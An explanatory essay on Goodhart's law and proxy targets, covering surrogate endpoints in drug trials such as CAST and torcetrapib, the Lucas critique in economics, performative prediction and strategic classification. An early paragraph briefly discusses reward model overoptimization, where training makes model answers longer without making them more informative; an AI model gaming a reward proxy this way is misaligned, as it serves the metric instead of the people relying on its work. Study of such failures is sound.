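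These calculations use only the joint distribution of metric and goal, and causal graphs with very different implications can share one joint distribution. Suppose all variables are normally distributed with mean 0. In the first model, G has variance 2 and M = G + noise, with noise of variance 1. In the second, M has variance 3 and G = ⅔M + noise, with noise of variance ⅔. Passive data on M and G cannot distinguish these models. In both, the average goal among cases with M above a high threshold m approaches two-thirds of m as m increases. But setting M to 3 gives an average goal of 0 in the first model and 2 in the second.

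In *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models*, the condition that a variable has a certain value picks out the same set of outcomes whether someone observes the value or forces it. Observing and forcing differ in the probabilities with which each variable responds to its causes. A model that describes optimisation only as a region of permitted states therefore can't distinguish selecting outcomes with a certain value from forcing that value.

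*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also blurs the distinction between selecting answers that have a feature and changing answers to have it. It describes causal Goodhart as selecting on a feature, such as the length of an answer, without any gain in quality. But if informative answers tend to be longer, picking the longer of two existing answers should on average give the more informative one. The gain disappears when training makes answers longer without making them more informative.

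A threshold model can represent the causal failure if the cases it selects among are actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases are "proposals", and a proposal can be an action, scored by what would happen if someone carried it out. If a sailor can leave the barometer alone, tap it or hold up the needle, the chance of a storm is the same in each case. The barometer reading and the weather correlate strongly across days but not at all across these actions, so choosing the action with the highest reading does not make a storm less likely.

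El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The candidate algorithms differed in how far they adjusted after each reply, and the metric came from a simulation that underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidates, metric and goal correlated at 0.8. The candidate with the best metric score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, when a score of 56,539 was available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but they argue that tests on fixed data miss such effects because an algorithm in use can change the people who produce its future data.

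In the workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that learning from data with a causal structure, without taking that structure into account, leads to misalignment between the true goal and the metric. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each includes the goal, the metric and the variables the model learns from, and some include hidden variables.

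## What happened when medicine treated correlates of health?

Researchers have tried pushing on correlates of health in randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance so that on average the groups differ only in treatment. Patients want to feel better and live longer, but a trial that waits for deaths may need thousands of people and several years. So researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or physical sign that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. Examples are blood pressure, cholesterol and tumour size. The surrogate is a proxy M, and the patient's health is the goal G. Regulators often accept surrogates too. Fleming and DeMets noted in 1996 that in many countries a company could get a drug approved for high blood pressure by showing that it lowered blood pressure.

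### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some people have frequent premature beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of dying from heart complications, so suppressing them seemed like a way to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs that suppress them, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs, although no trial had tested whether they reduced deaths.

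The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling heart attack patients in 1987 to find out. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how doctors first gave patients the drugs openly and randomised only those whose arrhythmia responded. The trial therefore tested the drugs on people whose arrhythmia they were known to suppress. After randomisation, neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting a drug and who was getting a placebo.

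*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide with 743 on placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators stopped both drugs early, and later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

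Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. So the drugs suppressed everyday irregular beats but made fatal ones more common. Fainting, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for them would have had no warning. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

CAST shows that giving these drugs to these patients was a mistake. It doesn't show that premature beats are harmless, because the beats might do some damage while the drugs do more in another way. The trial covered only people who had survived a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to patients with other kinds of heart disease for whom there was no direct evidence.

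Fleming and DeMets list similar failures. Among patients who had recovered from atrial fibrillation, another arrhythmia, 50% of those on quinidine kept a normal rhythm for a year, against 25% of those not on it, but mortality was also higher with the drug, at 2.9% against 0.8%. Milrinone helped failing hearts pump more blood and let patients exercise longer, but 29% of patients on it died, against 23% on placebo. Fleming and DeMets collected cases where surrogates misled, so their list doesn't show how often this happens.

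### A drug that raised HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels in the blood inside particles of fat and protein. Heart attacks are less common in people with more cholesterol in high-density particles (HDL) and more common in people with more cholesterol in low-density particles (LDL). The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles.

In the ILLUMINATE trial, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 patients either torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%. Both changes were in the desired direction, but patients on torcetrapib had major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate of patients on atorvastatin alone (95% confidence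 interval 1.09 to 1.44) and died at 1.58 times the rate (1.14 to 2.19). The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but the trial ended after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. The rise in blood pressure seemed an obvious possible cause of the harm, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more died less often than those whose pressure rose less. This doesn't completely rule out blood pressure as a cause, because it compares patients who responded differently to the drug and may have differed in other ways too. Barter and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was unknown and that blocking CETP might itself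 be harmful.

The trial therefore leaves open whether raising HDL improves health. It may do nothing, or it may help but torcetrapib's other effects outweighed the benefit. To tell which is true, researchers would need a way to raise HDL that changes little else.

### Inherited variants as an experiment

Some people inherit a gene variant that raises HDL. A child gets one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so the children who inherit the variant are like patients assigned at conception to slightly higher HDL for life. Their diet, income or later illnesses can't have affected which copy they got. Researchers call the comparison of carriers with non-carriers Mendelian randomisation.

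The method needs three conditions. The variant must change the marker, it must not be associated with other causes of the disease, and it must affect the disease only through the marker. If they hold, and effects are linear, then

effect of marker on disease = (effect of variant on disease) / (effect of variant on marker)

*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) first looked at 15 variants known to affect HDL. For six of them, the version that raised HDL was associated with fewer heart attacks. But all six also changed LDL or triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood, so they broke the third condition.

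One variant, in the gene for endothelial lipase, seemed to affect HDL alone. About 2.6% of people carry it, and their HDL is 0.14 mmol/L higher on average. Given the ordinary association between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack, an odds ratio of 0.87. Across 20 studies, with 20,913 heart attack cases and 95,407 people without one, the odds ratio was 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11).

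Voight and colleagues then combined 14 variants that affect HDL but not LDL or triglycerides into a genetic score. As a check on the method, they did the same with 13 variants that affect only LDL. The table gives the odds ratio for a heart attack when each marker is one standard deviation higher.

| Marker | People whose level happens to be higher | People whose genes make it higher |
|---|---|---|
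| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The HDL estimate is too close to 1 to fit the strong protection that the association suggests, though the interval does not rule out a modest benefit. The LDL check shows that the method can detect an effect when there is one.

Other genetic evidence mostly points the same way. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes Danish carriers of ABCA1 mutations that lower HDL by 17 mg/dL for life. In one of the cohorts, people with HDL that much lower had 1.7 times the rate of heart disease, but the odds ratio for heart disease in carriers was 0.93 (0.53 to 1.62). *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* argues that the genetic findings are inconsistent, since two common variants that reduce CETP activity raise HDL and are associated with less heart disease. Voight and colleagues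 also found a 4% lower risk with a CETP variant, but that variant lowers LDL as well, so the result doesn't show whether higher HDL or lower LDL reduced the risk.

Later drug trials were also disappointing. In the AIM-HIGH trial, adding niacin to simvastatin raised HDL and lowered triglycerides but didn't reduce cardiovascular events. *CANHEART*, a 2016 article, reports that niacin and the CETP inhibitors had consistently failed to improve clinical outcomes in large trials. In 2017, the REVEAL trial found slightly fewer coronary events with another CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, but that drug also lowers LDL.

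Some researchers now suspect that total HDL cholesterol is too crude a measure. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* reviews genetic studies in which more cholesterol in medium-sized HDL particles was associated with less cardiovascular disease, while more cholesterol in larger particles was associated with more. If this is right, a drug could raise total HDL by adding the wrong kind of particle.

### A marker that has held up

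LDL cholesterol has been a much better target for treatment. The evidence that lowering it reduces the risk of coronary disease comes from randomised trials, such as the simvastatin trial mentioned earlier, and from people who inherit high or low levels. Voight and colleagues found that for nine of ten variants that raise LDL, carriers had more heart attacks. *Lifelong Reduction of LDL-Cholesterol Related to a Common Variant in the LDL-Receptor* (Linsel-Nitschke, Götz and colleagues, 2008) found that a variant that lowers LDL for life reduced the risk of coronary disease.

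The variants act in different ways. One is near the gene for the receptor that removes LDL from the blood, and another is near the gene for the enzyme that statins such as simvastatin block. The first raises LDL by 0.23 mmol/L and the risk of a heart attack by 23%, and the second raises them by 0.06 mmol/L and 4%. A single variant or drug might harm the heart by a route unrelated to LDL, but it is much less likely that many unrelated ways of changing LDL all have side effects that look like an effect of LDL.

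Randomised trials also support lowering blood pressure, at least with some drugs. Fleming and DeMets cite a programme that treated mild hypertension in steps, starting with diuretics, and cut total mortality by 17%. They accept blood pressure as a reliable surrogate when the treatment is a low-dose diuretic, but warn that it could mislead when the treatment is a new type of drug with other effects.

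### Prentice's criterion

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice had made this dependence on the treatment part of the definition of a surrogate. A marker qualifies only if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For example, smoking habits might be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of educational programmes to prevent the disease, but they would be useless in a trial of a drug meant to prevent lung cancer in people who go on smoking.

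To make the definition usable, Prentice required that the outcome be independent of treatment once we know the marker. Writing T for the treatment, a simplified version is

P(G | M, T) = P(G | M)

Prentice stated this for death rates over time, given the whole history of the marker. The marker must also predict the outcome, so that P(G | M) differs from P(G). If the first condition holds in a randomised trial, then

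P(G | T) = Σ_m P(G | m) · P(m | T)

If a treatment doesn't change the distribution of the marker, P(m | T) is the same in both groups, and so is P(G | T). A treatment that affects the outcome must therefore also change the distribution of the marker. Inferring an effect on the outcome from an effect on the marker requires the further assumption that the changes in the marker don't cancel out in their effect on average risk.

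The criterion is strict. If a cancer drug shrinks tumours but its toxicity kills some patients, then patients with equally shrunken tumours have different death rates with and without the drug, and tumour shrinkage fails the criterion. Prentice also considered using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without it have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women who have it face the same risk. One definition may not meet both requirements.

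To check the criterion, researchers need data on the outcome the surrogate was supposed to replace. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

A marker can also meet the criterion even if changing it doesn't affect the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore common causes of marker and outcome. Suppose a treatment adds 1 to the marker M and, by a separate route, 1 to the outcome G, and a shared cause Z accounts for all other variation in both. Then M = T + Z and G = T + Z, where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Marker and outcome are equal in every patient, so the criterion holds perfectly. But the marker has no effect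 on the outcome, so a second treatment that raised only the marker wouldn't help patients.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can improve a marker that benefits the outcome and still make the outcome worse. They called this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can happen even with markers that meet several published criteria.

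The paradox can arise from a harmful side effect alone, but it can also arise when the treatment works entirely through the marker. Suppose there are 100 patients, and each has a good or a bad marker value. For 70 of them the marker makes no difference, and 7 die either way. Of the other 30, 3 die if the marker is good and 15 die if it is bad. Without treatment, the marker is bad in the 70 and good in the 30. The drug makes it good in the 70 and bad in the 30.

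| | Patients with a good marker | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Drug | 70 | 7 + 15 = 22 |
| Marker set to good in everyone | 100 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Marker set to bad in everyone | 0 | 7 + 15 = 22 |

If every patient had a good marker, 12 fewer would die than if none did, so a good marker is better for patients on average. The drug more than doubles the number of patients with a good marker but causes 12 extra deaths, because it worsens the marker in the people who need a good one and improves it in the people who don't.

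This drug fails Prentice's criterion, but checking that requires recording deaths. Among patients with a bad marker, 10% die without the drug and 50% die with it. If a trial recorded only the marker, the drug would appear to have a large benefit.

Another approach, principal stratification, compares what would happen to the same patients with and without treatment. According to the CONSORT-Surrogate guideline, principal stratification requires, among other things, that a treatment affect the outcome only in patients whose marker it affects. The drug in the example meets this condition, because every extra death is in a patient whose marker it worsened. The approach also requires that the marker predict the outcome well in a future trial, which is much harder to establish.

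### Testing a marker across many trials

Much of the current work on validating surrogates therefore compares the results of many randomised trials. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the marker and on the outcome. They fit a line through these pairs of effects and ask how well it would predict the effect on the outcome in a new trial. Researchers usually also check whether patients with better markers live longer.

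In advanced colorectal cancer, one possible surrogate for survival is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The two had a correlation of 0.82 across patients, and the treatment effects on them had a correlation of 0.99 across trials. The reduction in risk was about 19% smaller for death than for progression. A new treatment would need to reduce the rate of progression or death by at least 14% before researchers could predict any gain in survival. These results are encouraging, but a single trial with large effects strongly influenced them.

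The method has limits even with plenty of trials. Each trial assigns patients to treatments at random, but nothing randomizes which trials have large effects on the marker, so those trials may also use higher doses or enrol different patients. The line also describes only the kinds of treatment it was fitted to. Someone who had fitted a line to statin trials, with LDL as the marker, would have expected torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks, because it lowered LDL by a quarter. Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates in smaller, earlier trials to decide which treatments to test in a large trial. With rare exceptions, they think the large trial should measure what happens to the patients.

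## Why do statistical relations change when a policy relies on them?

A line fitted to past drug trials may not predict the effects of a new kind of drug. In economics, a fitted line can fail even when a policy acts on the same variable as before, because people learn about the policy and respond to that variable differently. In 1976, a year after Goodhart's paper on monetary policy, the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the large statistical models of the time could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for predicting the effects of different policies. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

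### Spending and expected income

A small model shows how it works. Suppose people decide what to spend this year by looking at the income they expect next year, with both measured as departures from the average:

spending = a × (expected income next year) + noise

Income that is high this year tends to be fairly high next year too. Let r be the share that carries over:

income next year = r × (income this year) + a shock that nobody can foresee

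People who know this expect an income of r times what they have now, so

spending = a × r × (income this year) + noise

A statistician who plots spending against current income will find a slope of a × r, which is 0.9 if a = 1 and r = 0.9. The slope may stay at 0.9 for decades, and forecasts of spending from income will work well.

Now suppose the government evens out incomes by taxing people more after good years and paying them more after bad ones, so that only a tenth of any rise carries over and r falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Once people understand the change, an extra 100 of income raises spending by 10, while the old slope predicts 90. Yet a is still 1, and people still spend whatever they expect to earn.

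The slope changes only as fast as people's expectations do. If nobody noticed the new taxes, people would keep expecting nine-tenths of a good year to last, and the slope would stay at 0.9 until they learned better. Lucas accepted this, and thought economists could predict responses to a rule that people know and understand, but that nobody could forecast how a string of unannounced decisions would change behaviour. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence."

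### A true cause whose effect changes

In the spending model, current income is a real cause of spending, whereas pushing a barometer's needle never affects the weather. If an experimenter gave randomly chosen people a raise that they took for an ordinary one, their spending would rise by 0.9 for each unit of extra income, as the fitted line predicts. A policy that changes how long raises last changes what a raise implies about next year's income, and so changes its effect on spending.

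When the government changes how income develops, the rule that connects income to spending changes too. This conflicts with Pearl's assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, at least if the graph contains only this year's income and spending. Adding expected income to the graph resolves the conflict. Current income and the government's tax rule both have arrows into expected income, which has an arrow into spending. The mechanism for spending is then the same before and after the reform.

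Lucas wrote λ for the parameters of the government's policy rule and θ for the parameters of people's behaviour, such as the slope of 0.9. Most models of the time treated θ as fixed. Lucas wrote it as θ(λ), because a change in the rule alters both the policy variable's path and how people react to that path. An economist who wants to compare policies has to estimate how θ depends on λ.

The idea is older than 1976. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it keeps holding when other parts of the system change. His example was a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure precisely how the speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal, and can drive by that relation, but it may fail if something in the engine changes. In the spending model, a is more autonomous than the slope a ×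 r. Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms, and referred readers to Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen.

Autonomy comes in degrees, and a relation that holds under one change may not hold under another. Even *a* would change if a new state pension gave people less reason to save.

### Tax credits and the Phillips curve

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds firms part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms took every tax change to be permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight a recession wants firms to think it is temporary, so that they will buy now instead of later. Lucas worked through a case where the credit lasts one year on average, with gaps of about five years. Switching it on then raises the stock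 of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implies. He expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller, since firms cannot adjust fully within a year. In this case, a government relying on the old relation would underestimate the credit's effect.

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. The big forecasting models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

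In Lucas's explanation of the curve, a seller knows the price of her own goods but not yet the general level of prices. She gains from producing more if higher demand for her goods has raised their price relative to others, but not if all prices have risen together. She can't tell which has happened, so when her price rises unexpectedly, she assumes both are partly responsible and produces a little more. Unexpected inflation therefore raises output. If average inflation stays the same for years, the data will show a steady relation between inflation and output.

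Suppose output rises half a percent above normal for each point by which inflation exceeds what sellers expected. If inflation has averaged 2% and sellers expect that to continue, a year of 4% inflation brings output 1% above normal. If the government then makes 4% the usual rate, sellers come to expect 4% and output returns to normal, though the old curve predicts output 1% above normal every year. The policy raises both actual and expected inflation, and their effects on output cancel. It therefore violates Woodward and Hitchcock's condition that a push must leave the goal's other causes unchanged.

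More erratic policy also shrinks the rise in output that a given amount of unexpected inflation causes. If the general price level varies more, sellers will attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond less to it.

Economists had tried to check whether the trade-off was permanent by adding past inflation to their equations and simulating a long period of high inflation. Lucas showed that this check can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of any unusual inflation carries over to the next year. Sellers allow for that, so if the fitted equation has a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation, it has −0.25 on last year's. The permanent gain in output is zero in Lucas's model, but the coefficients add up to 0.25, so the simulation would show a permanent gain of a quarter of a percent for each point of inflation.

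### How much it matters in practice

People don't rethink their whole view of monetary policy each time a central bank changes interest rates. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) try to separate the decisions that people see as routine from those that make them think the policy itself has changed. In their model, the central bank occasionally switches between regimes of low and high money growth. People can't see which regime is in force, so they infer it from past money growth. An intervention then has a direct effect, which it would have if beliefs about the regime stayed the same, and a further effect through any change in those beliefs.

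One study compared two pushes of the same total size, with the central bank following a regime of either about 3% or about 13% money growth a year. The first push raised money growth slightly every month for four years. People gradually concluded that the bank had switched regimes, and this lowered output by nearly 4%, enough to cancel the direct gain. The second push was very large but lasted only four months. People quickly became almost certain of a switch, then returned to their old view, and after four years the change in beliefs had little effect on output. A small, sustained push can therefore do more damage to a fitted model than a large, brief one. When the regimes were closer together, at 6.4% and 9.4%, neither push had much effect through beliefs.

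Leeper and Zha measure how large a policy's direct effects are compared with their normal variation in the past. They call a policy modest if those effects are well below two standard deviations. If the Federal Reserve had held its interest rate at 8.20% for four years from September 1990, the effect on output would have been about seven standard deviations, so their model's forecast for that policy deserves little trust. Raising the rate for four months that autumn would have counted as modest, but it would still have mattered a good deal. In their model, the chance that the economy would shrink in 1991 was 53% with the increase and 27% with the path the Fed actually took.

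The method helps least with policies unlike any in the past, which are often the ones where a government most needs a forecast. Leeper and Zha also warn that their measure can mislead if people are already unsure which regime they are in. In an interview with the Richmond Fed, Leeper described two overreactions to Lucas. Some economists decided they could no longer analyse policy with statistical models. Others thought models built up from individual decisions had solved the problem and let them fine-tune the economy.

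Another way to judge how much the Lucas critique matters is to check whether statistical relations broke down after a known change of policy. Estimates suggest that the Federal Reserve responded to inflation much more strongly after the 1970s. By one estimate, it raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in 1960–79 and by 1.53 points in 1987–97. If Lucas was right, simple models that forecast output and inflation from their own past values should have broken down at about that time, but several studies found them fairly stable.

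In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002), Glenn Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead, so that the Lucas critique applies by construction. Halfway through each simulation, he changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the Fed's had changed. He then fitted a simple backward-looking model to the data and ran a standard test for a break, repeating this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rule. The test should report a break in 5% of samples when there is none. When the policy had changed, it reported a break in 6% of samples in the median case and 15.8% in the highest.

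The stability of the simple models doesn't refute Lucas, because the test would probably have missed the effect. But Rudebusch also compared the fitted coefficients directly and found that they changed little from one rule to another. His evidence suggests the effect was real but small for the policy changes the United States had been through, and that it depended heavily on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. The economist Jesper Lindé had found large shifts in a different artificial economy, but Rudebusch thought that economy matched actual business cycles poorly.

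Rudebusch's simulations also left out the case of a central bank that raises its rate by less than inflation. Such a weak response makes his model economy unstable, so he had to strengthen the Fed's estimated pre-1980 response. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, simulated this case and found that a change in the rule altered both the coefficients of the simple model and the size of its errors. The change in the errors matters for Rudebusch's conclusion because the usual test for a break assumes that they are equally variable before and after.

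### Learning about a new rule from old surprises

Economists have long used surprise decisions by central banks as natural experiments. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) ask when economists can use such surprises to predict what an entirely different policy rule would do. An earlier method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha imitates a new rule by adding a new surprise in each period to put the interest rate where the rule would have set it. But the people in that exercise never expect the rule to hold next period. Someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage cares about next year's interest rates, so she would behave differently if she knew about the rule.

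McKay and Wolf instead combine several surprises that all arrive at the start, including news about future policy. They choose the combination so that people expect the same path of interest rates as under the new rule.

The spending model shows why this works. Suppose past data include ordinary income rises, and also announcements that changed only next year's income. After an ordinary rise of 100, people expect 90 more next year and spend 90 more. After news that they will earn 80 less next year, they spend 80 less. Together, the two changes raise income by 100 now and by an expected 10 next year, and raise spending by 10. This is the correct prediction for a policy with r = 0.1, and it can be made without knowing a or having seen the policy in operation.

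The method assumes that the economy responds in proportion to the size of a push, and that policy affects people only through the path they expect for the interest rate (or whatever the policymaker sets). McKay and Wolf show that many standard models meet the second assumption, but it fails when people use policy to work out something the policymaker knows and they don't. Proportional responses are a poor assumption for a change in the economy's long-run state, such as a higher inflation target, so the method is not well suited to Lucas's question about permanently higher inflation.

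The method also needs a lot of data, in principle a separate surprise for each future period that matters. Economists have only a few, so McKay and Wolf choose the mixture of them that comes closest to the new rule. They tried this with two well-known series of interest-rate surprises, one with short-lived changes in the rate and one with more gradual changes. For one kind of shock to investment, they could closely imitate several quite different rules, but not one that held the interest rate constant.

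### Predictions that change what they predict

The same kind of problem arises when people act on a machine-learning model's predictions. A bank that predicts who will default may charge risky borrowers more, and the higher payments may push some of them into default. Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized this in 2020 as performative prediction. Their main idea, according to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), is performative stability. A model is performatively stable if its predictions match the outcomes that follow when people act on them.

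Take a group of similar borrowers, and suppose that 5% would default if the bank predicted no defaults. Each point of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add half a point of defaults:

default rate = 5% + 0.5 × (predicted rate)

The bank first predicts that 5% of borrowers will default, and 7.5% do. It retrains the model on the new data and predicts 7.5%, but 8.75% default. After enough rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%. The model is now accurate and further retraining doesn't change it, but half of the defaults happen because of its predictions.

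Researchers also define performative risk as a model's average error on the outcomes that its own use brings about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk in the class considered. For the bank, with error measured as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the risk is 0.09 at the stable prediction of 10% and 0.05 at a prediction of 0%. The optimal model therefore predicts that nobody will default. It is wrong about 5% of borrowers, but its use makes default rarer and so easier to predict.

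Low performative risk is not necessarily good for borrowers either. Suppose each point of predicted risk adds 0.95 points of defaults instead of 0.5. Predicting that everyone will default then gives the lowest possible error, because the prediction makes everyone default. Accuracy is a proxy for what the bank wants, but a model can raise its accuracy by making people's behaviour more predictable. Stability doesn't prevent this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that predictions can closely match the outcomes they cause, in every group one might check, and still have the highest performative risk.

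*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) puts performative prediction into Pearl's terms. Putting a model into use is an intervention, and its prediction is one of the causes of the outcome. The paper concentrates on cases where a model affects the outcome only through its prediction, so two models that give a borrower the same score have the same effect on him. This resembles McKay and Wolf's assumption that people respond to the expected path of interest rates whatever rule produced it. Under this assumption, a bank could learn from old scores how a new model would affect borrowers. But if the old model always gave the same score to borrowers with the same records, the bank can't use the data to separate the score's effect from the record's without further assumptions. To do so without them, it would need some variation in scores that the records don't explain.

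*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues against searching for stable points, because predictions always change what they predict and institutions should keep responding to those changes. It also mentions a case in which using a model made it more accurate. According to the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, traders who used a well-known option-pricing formula moved actual prices closer to its predictions.

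### Scores that people try to raise

People who know how a score works may change the behavior or traits it measures to get a better score. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. Some of these changes can be what the designer wants, though earlier work treated them as gaming and tried to prevent them. Suppose a health insurer notices that gym members make fewer claims and offers them a discount. Some customers will join a gym for the discount and never go. If the insurer instead offers a discount for quitting smoking, and can check that people have quit, those who quit will be healthier.

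In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use a causal framework to separate gaming from improvement. A change is an improvement if it also changes the outcome the designer cares about. They prove that any procedure for designing scores that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem.

The two earlier models had identical data, but the proxy M caused the goal G in one, and G caused M in the other. Suppose a procedure always found a score that improved G if there was one, and otherwise reported that there was none. In the first model, it would reward people for raising M. In the second, rewarding M would not improve G, so the procedure would report that no such score exists. Its answer would therefore reveal whether M causes G, which the data on M and G can't show.

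Much of the earlier work tried to avoid this problem with a cost function, which states how much effort each change takes. If gaming takes a lot of effort and improvement takes little, people will choose to improve. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for designing such cost functions. A designer has to know which changes are gaming before making them harder.

The proof allows for good scores, but it implies that a designer who finds one has answered a causal question, perhaps without noticing. An insurer could offer the gym discount to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups' claims a few years later. But customers may respond differently to a permanent discount than to a short trial, just as firms respond differently to permanent and temporary tax credits. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which studies cases where changing the inputs to a score can also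 change the outcome, describes research in this area as still far from usable in real social settings.

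## How can a lever be told from a correlate?

An insurer could study its customers' records for years without learning whether a gym discount would make them healthier. Suppose 50 of 100 customers belong to a gym, and 40 of those members are in good health, compared with 10 of the 50 non-members. Exercise may be improving the members' health, but the records would look the same if gyms had no effect and healthy people were four times as likely as unhealthy people to join.

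Let M be gym membership and G good health. The rules of probability allow two ways of writing their joint distribution:

P(m, g) = P(m) · P(g | m) = P(g) · P(m | g)

The first product has one factor for each mechanism in the graph M → G, and the second has one for each mechanism in G → M, so either graph can reproduce any data on M and G exactly. But if everyone joined a gym, 80% would be in good health under M → G, compared with 50%, the same as now, under G → M. A hidden common cause, such as spare time, could produce the same records, and then the share would also stay at 50%.

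More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Statisticians call an effect identifiable if every causal model that fits both the data and the stated assumptions gives the same value for it. Without assumptions, the effect of gym membership is not identifiable.

The records do limit the possible effect of membership. If everyone joined, nothing would change for the 40 healthy members and the 10 unhealthy ones, but the other 50 customers might all be healthy or all be unhealthy. Between 40% and 90% of customers would then be healthy. By the same reasoning, between 10% and 60% would be healthy if nobody belonged to a gym. The effect of membership on the share of healthy customers could therefore be anywhere from a 20-point drop to an 80-point rise. For a yes-or-no proxy and goal, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the data alone are never enough to determine even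 the direction of the effect.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Following Pearl, they sort questions into three layers, from lowest to highest: what we see, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. They show that, for almost any causal model, the facts at one layer do not determine the facts at the layers above it.

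"Almost" here means that a complete causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, such as a model in which Y always copies X. In that case, experiments on X and Y are enough to answer every question about what would have happened otherwise.

All the exceptions concern the step from experiments to what would have happened otherwise. The step from observation to intervention has none, because for every causal model there is another that gives the same observations but different effects. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, treatment and recovery are statistically independent. The data fit a model in which the treatment does nothing, but they also fit one in which treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. In the second model, a quarter of patients would recover only if treated,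 and none of them are treated in the observed data.

Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but causal conclusions need some causal knowledge to start from. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe this as needing assumptions beyond those that a study of associations needs.

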